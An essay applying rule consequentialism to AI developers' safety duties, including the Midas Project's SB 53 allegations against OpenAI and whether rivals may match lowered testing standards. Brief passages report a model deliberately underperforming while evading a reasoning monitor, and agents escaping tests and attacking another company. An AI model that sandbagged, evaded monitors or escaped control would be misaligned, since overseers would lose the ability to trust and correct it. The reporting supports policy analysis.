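A two-sign rule is worth having if impartial people use it, but it does net harm if biased competitors do. At the competitors' error rate, two signs raise the probability of a violation to only 64%, though the competitors may believe it is 88%. They need a third sign to reach 88%. Since few people can correct for a bias they don't notice, the rule should require more evidence from everyone who benefits from an accusation.

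Waiting for a third sign also helps impartial accusers in this example, but the table leaves out the harm from delay. While Avon gathers evidence, customers keep using a model that may be dangerous. If a true accusation did three times as much good as a false one did harm, the threshold would fall to 25%, and one sign would be enough.

All these figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the share of releases that break the norm, which nobody knows. If that share is 2%, two signs give only about a 57% probability of a violation. If it is 30%, one sign gives 77%. Avon's managers can't use this arithmetic to work out exactly how sure to be about Birch, but they can conclude that one missing page is probably not enough and that they should look for evidence of a different kind.

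### Asking the rival privately

Asking Birch is usually the easiest way to get new evidence. Avon should first save a dated copy of the web page, in case Birch later posts a backdated assessment. It should then write to Birch, saying what it looked for, where it looked and when it would like a reply.

Asking a rival about a suspected violation needs much less proof than accusing it, because a mistaken question does little harm. If an unnecessary question does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, asking is justified when the probability of a violation is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Lawmakers also match the standard of proof to the stakes. Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, "reasonable cause to believe" is enough to protect an employee who reports a violation, but a developer defending itself against a retaliation claim may need "clear and convincing evidence".

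Suppose 80% of violators fail to give a convincing answer, but only 10% of compliant developers do. Silence or evasion would then be a second sign of a violation and raise Avon's 47% to 88%. A convincing answer would instead lower the 47% to about 16%.

These numbers probably overstate how much Avon would learn by asking. Lawyers may advise even a blameless company to tell its competitors nothing. If half of all compliant developers stay silent for that reason, Birch's silence raises the probability only to about 59%. Asking is still worthwhile, since a good answer could end the matter in a day, but Avon should not treat silence as a confession. If the model poses an immediate and serious danger, Avon should not wait for a reply before warning the people who could stop it.

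### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the allegations concerned a preview of the model GPT-5.6 in June, its full release in July and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

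There is little doubt about which norm applies, since California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, states that it is the framework the law requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

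OpenAI's promises about these risks are less clear. Nolan and Forlini describe a commitment to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, its approach to which it calls "exploratory". But it also writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches.

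None of the three releases came with tiers. OpenAI rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra the same ratings except in cybersecurity, where Astra is the company's first model to reach Critical. The card's change log lists six updates between September 9 and September 29, none of which adds a tier.

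The two sets of categories overlap, so it is possible to work out some of what is missing for Astra.

| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers defined there | Nearest Preparedness Framework rating for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 1 to 3 | Critical, which closely matches Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 1 to 3 | High for biological and chemical, which closely matches Tier 2 |
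| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Below High for AI self-improvement, no overall rating |

In the first two categories, OpenAI omitted little besides the tier label. For example, Tier 3 for cyber offense describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI describes Astra in almost the same words.

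OpenAI's published test results on loss of control, however, don't show which tier the company thinks Astra belongs in. A Tier 2 model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Astra tried to solve maths problems secretly while writing software, another monitor always noticed.

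OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. These statements do not explain why the tiers are missing.

### What remains open to interpretation

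The Midas Project's case about loss of control can be put as a dilemma. If OpenAI did not assess Astra for this risk under its framework, it failed to follow the framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. OpenAI could answer that the monitoring and alignment tests in the system card are that summary, and that tiers were not yet "appropriate and practicable" for a risk it still finds hard to classify. The quoted phrase gives this answer some support, but the answer fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk.

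OpenAI could also argue that its Preparedness Framework ratings satisfy the law, since it says that the two frameworks "together" describe its practices. That argument would address the missing labels for cyber and biological risks better than the missing judgment about loss of control. SB 53's good-faith exception would not excuse either omission, because it protects only reasonable statements, such as OpenAI's claim to have complied, and not a failure to follow the framework.

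OpenAI said that it was starting the June preview with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request and would keep testing during the preview. If the preview was mainly for evaluation, it was not a deployment under SB 53, and the duty to publish had not yet begun.

The same two organisations had already argued over ambiguous wording in February. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model, but the explanation would have been more convincing if OpenAI had published it before anyone knew which models it would exempt.

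A law that enforces companies' own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the promises were already weak. It found a median score of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, and some companies' commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

The Midas Project does not sell AI models, but it isn't a neutral judge. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said in 2025 that he had received a demand for all his documents about OpenAI's governance and investors (Fortune, 2025). That is a reason to check his interpretation of the framework carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the tiers are missing, which anyone can verify.

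California does not appear to have made any finding about the missing tiers. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state said it was investigating the Hugging Face attack and monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. It sued OpenAI in November over the attack and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still come up in the case.

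The state alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, a missing assessment of loss of control is more worrying. But this doesn't make it more likely that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a tier.

Suppose a rival of OpenAI is 98% sure that the tiers are missing, and the rival's lawyers think there is a 70% chance that the law required them. The probability of a violation is then 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, which is below the 75% threshold. Three releases without tiers are little more evidence of a violation than one, because an interpretation of the law that clears one would probably clear them all. On these figures, the rival could say that OpenAI published no tiers and ask why, but it should not say that OpenAI broke the law.

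## Whether a rival's violation permits lowering one's own safety standards

Imagine that Avon's private letter leads Birch to admit that it released its model without assessing it. Avon's own assessment will take several more weeks. Its sales team asks why Avon should keep losing customers to follow a rule that its rival ignores. The team proposes matching down, which means lowering one's own safety standard because a rival has lowered its own. Avon would skip the remaining tests and release its model now.

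The sales team can point to a qualification in Hooker's theory that seems to be on its side.

### The anti-free-riding clause

Hooker and Fletcher end their list of the rules that Hooker's theory supports with a qualification meant to discourage free riding, which is benefiting from other people's restraint without showing any oneself. The rules do not impose "a requirement of kindness or self-denying restraint" when the restraint would be "towards others who refuse to do the same for you". Hooker's reason, which Smith quotes, is that rule consequentialism must not make people sacrifice themselves for others who are "able to follow the same rule but won't".

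The clause qualifies every rule on the list, including the rules against injuring people and breaking promises, but it only covers restraint towards the people who refuse to return it. Birch's violation therefore does not cancel Avon's duty to test. An example of restraint the clause does cover is the two weeks' private notice that Avon may usually give Birch before publishing a minor flaw in one of Birch's models. If Birch publishes flaws in Avon's models without warning, Avon no longer owes it that notice.

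Avon tests its models mainly to protect the public, which has not refused Avon anything. For example, a model could help someone attack a hospital. The hospital's patients do not build AI models, so they are not "able to follow the same rule", and Hooker's reason for the clause does not apply to them.

Birch benefits from Avon's restraint too, since it gains customers every week that Avon spends testing, and the sales team could point this out in reply. But the clause would be absurd if any benefit to a violator triggered it. A restaurant that pays to keep its kitchen clean may lose business to a cheaper, dirtier one across the street, but it still owes its own diners clean food.

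Avon also cannot easily argue that testing is too great a burden. Hooker and Fletcher hold that the duties to do good and to prevent disasters require self-sacrifice only up to a significant total. Their rule against injuring others has no such limit, and it is more relevant here because Avon would be exposing people to a danger it created. Even for duties to help, Hooker and Fletcher deny that one's share depends on what everyone else does. They think that when many people could help but most are unwilling, the best rule still requires help from those who can give it.

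### The polluted river

A better argument for the sales team is that Avon's testing may no longer protect anyone if Birch's model has already put the public in danger.

Hooker discusses a river that stays healthy if at least 90% of the factories along it take their waste elsewhere. Once most of them dump it in the river, a factory that keeps paying for disposal bears a cost without making the river any cleaner. Smith reports that Hooker thinks it would be unfair to require this sacrifice, and suggests that Hooker could adopt a rule that you ought not to contribute to a public good if contributing is costly and so many others have stopped that your contribution could not secure it.

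Hooker is wary of the opposite rule, which would excuse a factory from contributing when enough others already do. He cites the philosopher Richard Brandt's objection that most people would find it too easy to believe that enough others were contributing. When giving up would save them money, people probably find it just as easy to believe that a cause is lost.

Smith has a more technical objection to such rules, which she illustrates with only three factories. The river survives if one factory dumps its waste but not if two do. Each owner can dump waste for nothing or pay to burn it, and the owners cannot make an agreement. The code gives each of them three instructions:

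- If both of the others dump their waste, dump yours.
- If exactly one of the others dumps, burn yours.
- If neither of the others dumps, dump yours.

The reason for the last instruction, which may look odd, is that one factory's waste does no harm and burning it costs money. The table shows what happens in each case.

| Factories that dump | River | Does everyone follow the code? |
|---|---|---|
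| 0 | Healthy | No. Each should dump, because neither of the others does. |
| 1 | Healthy | Yes |
| 2 | Polluted | No. The two that dump should burn, and the third should dump. |
| 3 | Polluted | Yes |

Everyone can be following the code whether one factory dumps or all three do. The first outcome is about as good as possible and the second is terrible, so "what would happen if everyone followed this code?" has no single answer. Smith concludes that a code with conditional rules like these may have no determinate expected value, in which case nobody can show that it is better than any other. Assuming 90% acceptance doesn't solve the problem, because among many rivers there will still be some where all three owners accept the code. Telling the owners to do whatever produces the most good in their circumstances doesn't solve it either, because when all three dump, none of them could improve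 matters by acting differently alone.

A rule for AI developers can have the same defect. Two companies follow the rule "test your models if your rivals test theirs, and otherwise don't" if they both test, but they also follow it if they both release models without testing them.

### Yeo's reply

Shang Long Yeo's reply to Smith argues that rule consequentialists can treat uncertainty about compliance like any other uncertainty. They can estimate how likely each pattern of compliance is and use those estimates to calculate a code's expected value.

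Suppose a healthy river with one factory dumping is worth 100 and a polluted river is worth 0. If Smith's conditional code produces the healthy pattern with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p*. A simpler rule, "always burn your waste", also keeps the river healthy but makes the third owner pay for burning, so suppose it is worth 95. Smith's code is then better only if *p* is above 95%.

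Yeo admits that people with no evidence about *p* could reasonably disagree about it. Treating the two patterns as equally likely gives 50%. But any of the three factories could be the one that dumps, so one could also count four equally likely outcomes, three of them healthy, which gives 75%. Yeo would estimate *p* through experiments in which people try to follow the code, and notes that economists have already run fairly similar ones. Without such evidence, one could choose the code whose worst outcome is least bad. With the numbers above, all these methods favour the plain rule unless the experiments go extremely well.

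Yeo also argues that Smith's objection proves too much. A law that requires at least one parent to take ten days of leave each year can be fully complied with in three ways: the first parent takes the leave, the second does, or both do. Few philosophers would say this makes the law impossible to evaluate.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Smith doesn't say whether there is no fact about what would happen or we just can't find it out. Yeo answers only the second version, but that is the one that matters to anybody choosing a rule. Still, a rule can have a determinate value and be bad. The trouble with "test only if your rivals test" is that once nobody tests, everyone is complying, and the rule gives no company a reason to start again.

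### Regan's proposal

Smith thinks an older theory may escape the problem. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, begins with two convictions that most utilitarians find compelling. Each person should produce the best results possible in that person's circumstances, and so should each group. Three owners who all dump their waste meet the first requirement, since none could save the river alone, but fail the second because together they could easily have saved it.

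Regan proposes that each agent first identify the other agents who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves.

If all three factory owners are willing to cooperate, they have to save the river and can no longer excuse themselves by pointing at one another. If one insists on dumping, the other two burn their waste and the river survives. The third may dump too only if the other two insist on dumping. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a blog post about Regan's book, quotes his description of the theory as "adaptable". However many people follow it, they will produce the best results they can as a group, given what the others do. Regan proves that no traditional utilitarian theory has this property.

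The first step raises a puzzle, because before I can count you as a cooperator, I need to know whether you are prepared to cooperate with me, and that may depend on whether you have counted me as one. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan thinks Harrison was wrong and argues this in two admittedly difficult chapters. The puzzle is less serious for companies because they can talk to each other. Yeo points out that the river case resembles what game theorists call an assurance game, in which people are willing to do their part if they expect others to, and that communication tends to resolve such games quickly.

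Regan's theory is a rival to rule consequentialism, but his two steps would also make a reasonable rule within it, since they are short enough to teach. Under this rule, Avon would have to ask which other developers still test their models, and what they could achieve together given that Birch does not. Their best plan would include giving up testing only if testing no longer protected anyone, as with the waste from the third factory.

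### Threshold harms and additive harms

The damage to the river is a threshold harm. Waste from two factories ruins it, and waste from a third does no further damage. With an additive harm, each contribution makes things worse no matter how many came before it, so restraint always prevents some harm.

Let each untested release carry a 2% risk of disaster, independent of every other release, and assume for simplicity that testing removes the risk. If only Birch skips its tests, the risk is 2%. If Avon matches down, the probability of at least one disaster is

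1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.0396, or about 3.96%

Avon has nearly doubled the risk of a disaster. If each disaster would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths rises from 200 to 400. A developer that gives up testing adds only slightly less risk when many others have already done so. Nine untested releases carry a combined risk of 16.6% and ten carry 18.3%, so the tenth developer still adds about 1.7 percentage points.

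The assumption that the risks are independent matters much more. A group planning a chemical attack may need only one model that will help it. If Birch's model already will, an untested model from Avon might add little risk. If about three-quarters of the 2% came from dangers that the two models share, matching down would raise the total only to about 2.5%. If all of it came from shared dangers, the total would stay at 2%, as with the river.

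Developers should be slow to assume that a danger is shared. Avon's model may be better than Birch's at the dangerous task, or Birch may withdraw its model next month and leave Avon's as the only one that helps attackers. Other dangers don't overlap at all. If Avon's agents break out of a test and attack another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the attack plainly adds to any harm Birch's agents have done. And Avon can't tell which dangers its model shares with Birch's until it has assessed the model. So the argument from shared danger might justify dropping a particular safeguard after an assessment, but not skipping the assessment.

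The sales team might add that Avon's caution is dangerous, because customers who would have used Avon's model are using Birch's riskier one. This argument has some force if the risk grows with the number of users. But in the independent case, matching down would reduce the total risk only if a few weeks' delay at Avon added more than 1.96 percentage points to the risk from Birch's model, nearly doubling it.

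The distinction also separates two complaints people might make about Avon. In *What If Everyone Did That?*, Salomon (2025) argues that the title question expresses one particular objection, that somebody is making an exception of themselves. A person who drops litter in a clean neighbourhood relies on the neighbours who carry their rubbish home. While most developers still test, Avon would likewise be taking advantage of the public trust their testing earns. If nobody tested any more, that complaint would no longer apply, but Avon would still endanger people, and they could object to that whatever other companies did.

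### Matching down as a threat

The best argument for matching a rival's lower safety standards is that threatening to do so may deter the rival from lowering them. Birch skipped its tests to release its model before Avon's. If it had known that Avon would respond by releasing at once, it would have expected a much smaller head start and might have run the tests. The rule "match any rival that stops testing" could then lead to more testing than the rule "always test".

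Rule consequentialists have to consider whether threatening to match a rival's violations would deter them, because they count a rule's deterrent effects as well as what happens when people act on it. Suppose that Avon and Birch each release one model a year, and that each untested model carries an independent 2% risk. If Avon always tests and Birch skips its tests half the time, the average risk is 1% a year. Now suppose that Avon threatens to skip its tests whenever Birch does, and that Birch then skips only 20% of the time. The risk is 3.96% in the years when both skip and zero in the others, an average of 0.79%. With these figures, the threat makes people safer as long as it prevents at least about half of Birch's violations.

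Threatening to match Birch's violations might not prevent that many of them. Matching takes away Birch's head start but not the money it saved on testing, and Birch also has to believe the threat. Avon's staff would have to internalize both a rule to protect the public and a readiness to endanger it whenever Birch misbehaves. Teaching people both would be difficult, and they might well start cutting corners even when no rival had broken the rules.

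Avon will also sometimes believe that Birch has skipped its tests when it hasn't, and will then release an untested model in response to a violation that didn't happen. The table adds these false alarms to the example.

| Avon's policy | Birch skips its tests | False alarms when Birch has tested | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always test | 50% | Irrelevant | 1.00% |
| Match Birch | 20% | 0% | 0.79% |
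| Match Birch | 20% | 10% | 0.95% |
| Match Birch | 20% | 20% | 1.11% |

For observers who rely on a single warning sign, the error rates used earlier were 10% if they are impartial and 20% if they are biased. At 20%, the threat does more harm than good, even though it still deters most of Birch's violations.

If Birch also matches, so that both companies follow tit-for-tat (copying whatever the other side did last), one mistake can cause harm for years. Suppose Avon wrongly thinks that Birch skipped its tests, so it skips its own. The next year Birch copies Avon, and the year after that Avon copies Birch. Each year one of them releases an untested model, so after ten years the probability of at least one disaster is 18.3%, although neither company meant to be the first to skip its tests.

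### Reprisals in war

The law of war has long dealt with threats like this. A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop its own violations. Lawyers who accept reprisals at all generally insist that they be a last resort, be proportionate and end once the enemy complies. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners of war. A protocol added in 1977 forbids them against civilians, although some states have not accepted that ban.

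In *On Good People*, a dissertation defending rule consequentialism, Jenkins (2014) uses war to test Hooker's clause and finds it too permissive. Jenkins takes Hooker to mean that we need not follow a rule towards those who break it if following it would require a significant personal sacrifice. Soldiers face such sacrifices almost constantly, so the clause would let them abandon the rules of war at the first sign of an enemy violation, and unrestrained massacres and reprisals might follow. The philosopher Michael Walzer would instead hold soldiers to the rules until a catastrophe on the scale of a Nazi victory is imminent. Jenkins wants a standard between these two, under which soldiers must bear a substantial burden before the rules loosen at all. Some rules would hardly loosen even then. For example, a soldier may not use a human shield, even to save her own life.

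As Hooker and Fletcher word it, the clause is less permissive than Jenkins fears. It removes duties of restraint towards people who refuse to show restraint themselves, and most civilians in an enemy country have not refused. But Jenkins is surely right that people under pressure would interpret the clause broadly, and a rule consequentialist has to judge it partly by how people would use it.

Matching down is less wicked than a reprisal against civilians, because the harm is not intended. An army that bombs a town in reprisal means to hurt the people in it to put pressure on their government, whereas Avon would be trying to win back customers, and any harm to the public would be a side effect. Matching down would still fail the traditional conditions for reprisals. It is hardly a last resort, since Avon has not yet tried public criticism or a report to the authorities. Nor can Avon reliably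 end the harm when Birch complies, because if its model has already helped someone build a weapon, that help cannot be undone. Avon also has a weaker excuse than most soldiers, because it stands to lose only several weeks of sales.

### What company frameworks allow

SB 53 binds large developers to their own frameworks, so a developer that wants to be free to lower its safety standards to match a rival's has to write that freedom into its framework or revise the framework when the time comes.

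Some developers have reserved this option in their safety policies. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said, less specifically, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

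OpenAI added a more detailed provision in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company considers what to do if another developer builds or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of capability, on three conditions:

- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
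- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as catastrophes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The provision applies even if the rival has broken no law or promise, so it covers more than responses to rule-breakers. It drew immediate criticism, and Fortune (2025) reported objections to the shorter version in OpenAI's announcement, where the conditions were less prominent.

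The conditions address several of the problems above. Requiring rigorous confirmation reduces false alarms, and public acknowledgement lets outsiders challenge a mistake that suits the developer. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety". It stops a developer from falling below the worst offender's standards, but everyone else can still lower theirs until they are only slightly better than that offender, and they may follow if the offender lowers its standards again.

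Staying safer than the rival also does little to limit the total risk. Suppose Birch's model carries an independent 2% risk of disaster and Avon's carries 0.2% with full safeguards, for a total of about 2.2%. If Avon relaxed its safeguards until its model carried a 1% risk, that model would still be half as risky as Birch's, but the total would rise to almost 3%. Only the condition about overall risk rules this out, and only if an increase of more than a third counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI does not define. Read strictly, the condition allows relaxation for threshold harms but almost never for additive ones, which is roughly what a good rule would allow.

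A less conspicuous passage in the Preparedness Framework weakens these protections. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because rivals have already made the world more dangerous, without treating this as a change that OpenAI must announce. OpenAI may not intend this, but the passage does not rule it out.

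OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework contains no exception for careless rivals in its passages on acceptable risk and safety mitigations. OpenAI writes there that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. OpenAI could therefore breach SB 53 if it relied on the 2025 provision to weaken its safeguards. It might argue that a risk is acceptable if other models already pose it, but it would have to defend that reading to a regulator.

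In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still using the framework on September 1, when it announced Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. A rewrite could close the gap by applying the three conditions whenever OpenAI treats a rival's weak safeguards as a reason for weaker ones of its own. It could also state that no rival's conduct excuses skipping an assessment, since OpenAI needs the assessment to show that it has met the first condition.

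## Criticising a violator in public

Avon decides to keep testing, but it still has to respond to Birch, which has admitted releasing a model without assessing it. The easiest sanction to impose is blame, because Avon needs no inspectors, court or contract with Birch to say publicly that Birch broke its promise.

Sanctions that require little sacrifice from the people imposing them can also work better than those that require more. Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, had people play four rounds of a game in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a common pot. Some players could send notes about a group member to that person's future partners. Others could give up one point to take three away from a member. The option to send notes raised both cooperation and earnings. The option to punish lowered earnings and had no overall effect on cooperation,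 though it raised cooperation in the last two rounds.

### When blame is due

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean roughly that wrong acts are blameworthy. On this view, Avon can't consistently say that Birch acted wrongly but that nobody, including Birch's managers, should think any worse of the act.

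Mill's condition is met if Birch's managers feel guilty, so Avon doesn't necessarily have to issue a statement. But managers who skipped an assessment to gain a few weeks may not feel very guilty, and the company itself has no conscience. The remaining sanctions are law and public opinion, and opinion is the only one Avon can influence acting alone.

The encyclopedia distinguishes three questions for a consequentialist: what makes acts wrong, how people should decide what to do, and when blame is appropriate. "Full" rule consequentialists answer all three with rules justified by their consequences. "Global" consequentialists instead judge each act of blaming by its own effects, so they may have to blame a company for following the decision procedure they recommended.

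A full rule consequentialist asks which general rule about blame would have the best results, then applies that rule to Birch. Avon therefore shouldn't ask whether criticising Birch this week would do more good than staying silent. If it did, its commercial interests would probably bias it towards criticising violators that are taking its customers. A settled rule also lets other developers predict what will happen if they skip an assessment, and blame can deter them only if they expect it. The effects of criticism still matter as evidence about which rule to adopt.

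### How a good name sustains cooperation

Biologists and economists study the effects of reputation under the name "indirect reciprocity", in which people who help others receive help from third parties. In the standard model, one player at a time can accept a loss to give another player a larger benefit. Observers then label the first player good or bad, and players use these labels to decide whom to help.

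Under image scoring, the simplest labelling rule, observers count anyone who helps as good and anyone who refuses as bad, no matter whom they refused. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rule is unstable because players are supposed to refuse help to those with a bad reputation, but damage their own reputation by refusing.

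Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for better rules among those that also take account of both players' existing reputations. Of 256 possible rules, they picked out eight that keep cooperation stable even when players make mistakes. These are known as the "leading eight". Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, list what the eight have in common:

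- A good player who helps a good player stays good.
- Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad.
- A good player who refuses to help a bad player stays good.
- A bad player who helps a good player becomes good again.

The three remaining cases concern how to label someone who deals with a bad player. Each allows either label, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

Adding a third developer, Cedar, makes the difference clear. Everyone knows that Birch skipped its assessment, so Birch has a bad reputation. Birch asks Avon for a tool. Sharing it would lower Avon's total by 1 unit and raise Birch's by 3. Cedar watches what Avon does, then decides whether to give Avon help that would raise Avon's total by 3. The table shows Avon's total.

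| How Cedar judges | Avon helps Birch | Avon refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Leading eight, if helping a violator is acceptable | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Leading eight, if helping a violator is bad | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Under image scoring, Avon does better by helping the violator, but under any of the leading eight it does better by refusing, because Cedar regards the refusal as justified. Birch can restore its good reputation by helping Avon or Cedar later.

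If Cedar has never heard about the missing assessment, it will think Avon refused to help a company in good standing, and Avon will end up with 0 even under the leading eight. Public criticism can prevent this by giving Cedar the information it needs to judge Avon's refusal.

### What happens when observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. In 2018 Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated players who kept their own records, saw only some interactions and sometimes misread what they saw. Schmid and colleagues report that the leading eight no longer promoted cooperation effectively under these conditions. A single mistake can cause a series of disagreements. If I wrongly think Birch is good and you correctly think it is bad, we will disagree about Avon when it refuses Birch, and then about anyone who refuses Avon.

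Schmid and colleagues measured this in a simulated population of 90. A third of the players followed one of the leading eight, a third always helped and a third never did. When observers misread 5% of actions, the players who followed the norm thought badly of one another 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate. Schmid and colleagues then made these players more generous, so that they gave a good label in 5% of the cases that deserved a bad one under the norm. The players' bad opinions of one another rose to 12.5%, because a pardon that only one observer grants is another source of disagreement. Their good opinions of the players who never helped also rose, from 7.5% to 13.9%.

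Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's later mathematical analysis of the leading eight is more encouraging. They found that four of the norms keep cooperation close to its maximum when errors of judgment are rare, even though everyone judges privately. Two more keep it at about 80%, and under the last two it falls to half or less. This doesn't refute the 2018 result, since Fujimoto and Ohtsuki assume that everybody sees every interaction. They also tested the norms only against players who always help and players who never do, and the four best norms resist both kinds of player only when the benefit of help is less than about twice its cost.

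The four successful norms allow a good player to help a bad one and keep its good reputation, so two observers who disagree about Birch can still agree about a company that helps it. The two worst norms condemn all help to bad players, so observers who disagree about Birch also disagree about the companies that help it.

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains both sets of results by how closely observers' opinions agree. It proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent. If everyone watches every action and misjudges 2% of them, an observer who thinks well of a player can expect another observer to agree about 98% of the time under one of the four best norms, but only 50% under one of the two worst. Observers can also come to agree by talking to one another or relying on a public institution.

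These models treat reputations as only good or bad and leave out public statements, so they can't support detailed advice. But they suggest that Avon's criticism should cite evidence that anyone can check. Readers who can compare Birch's promise with a dated copy of its website will mostly reach the same conclusion. If Avon just calls Birch reckless, readers will rely on what they already thought of the two companies. Avon should also be slow to criticise companies merely for continuing to deal with Birch.

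### Evidence from naming and shaming

The best evidence that publicity deters violations comes from workplace safety in the United States. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when it issued a large fine, with a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violation itself, since workplaces with fines just above and just below it are otherwise similar.

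After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace's violations, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections for the same effect. But the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), which summarises Johnson's study, adds that workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of costly responses from their workers. Customers can respond too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about it.

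*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment in China that compared public and private complaints about polluting plants. Hourly emissions readings from sensors at 24,620 major plants are published, so regulators and the public can already see which plants break the limits. More than a third of the plants with these sensors did so in 2019. The researchers randomly assigned plants to different kinds of complaint, and volunteers acted on nearly 3,000 violations over eight months. Private complaints to the regulator or the company reduced violations by about 25% compared with plants that received no complaints. Posts on the social network Weibo, with essentially the same wording, reduced them by more than 60%.

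Much of this effect seems to come from pressure on the regulators. When the researchers added ten likes and shares to a post, regulators became 40% more likely to reply and almost 65% more likely to inspect the plant. So in both countries, publicity worked at least partly because somebody with power over the company was paying attention. Avon should expect less from criticism that reaches neither Birch's customers nor its regulators.

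Neither study tested criticism by a competitor. The closest evidence is about governments that criticise each other over human rights. Writing in Public Seminar, the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from friends and allies is more credible and more effective, but harder to obtain. Criticism from rivals is common, and it often backfires by provoking defiance. Birch's chief executive could likewise rally staff and customers by portraying Avon as a jealous competitor. The comparison isn't exact, since a customer can leave a company much more easily than a citizen can leave a country. Still, a business partner of Birch that is willing to raise the matter may achieve more than Avon can.

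### The criticism of xAI

In July 2025 researchers at two leading AI companies publicly criticised a third, Elon Musk's xAI, which had released its model Grok 4 on July 9 without a system card. Around the same time, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

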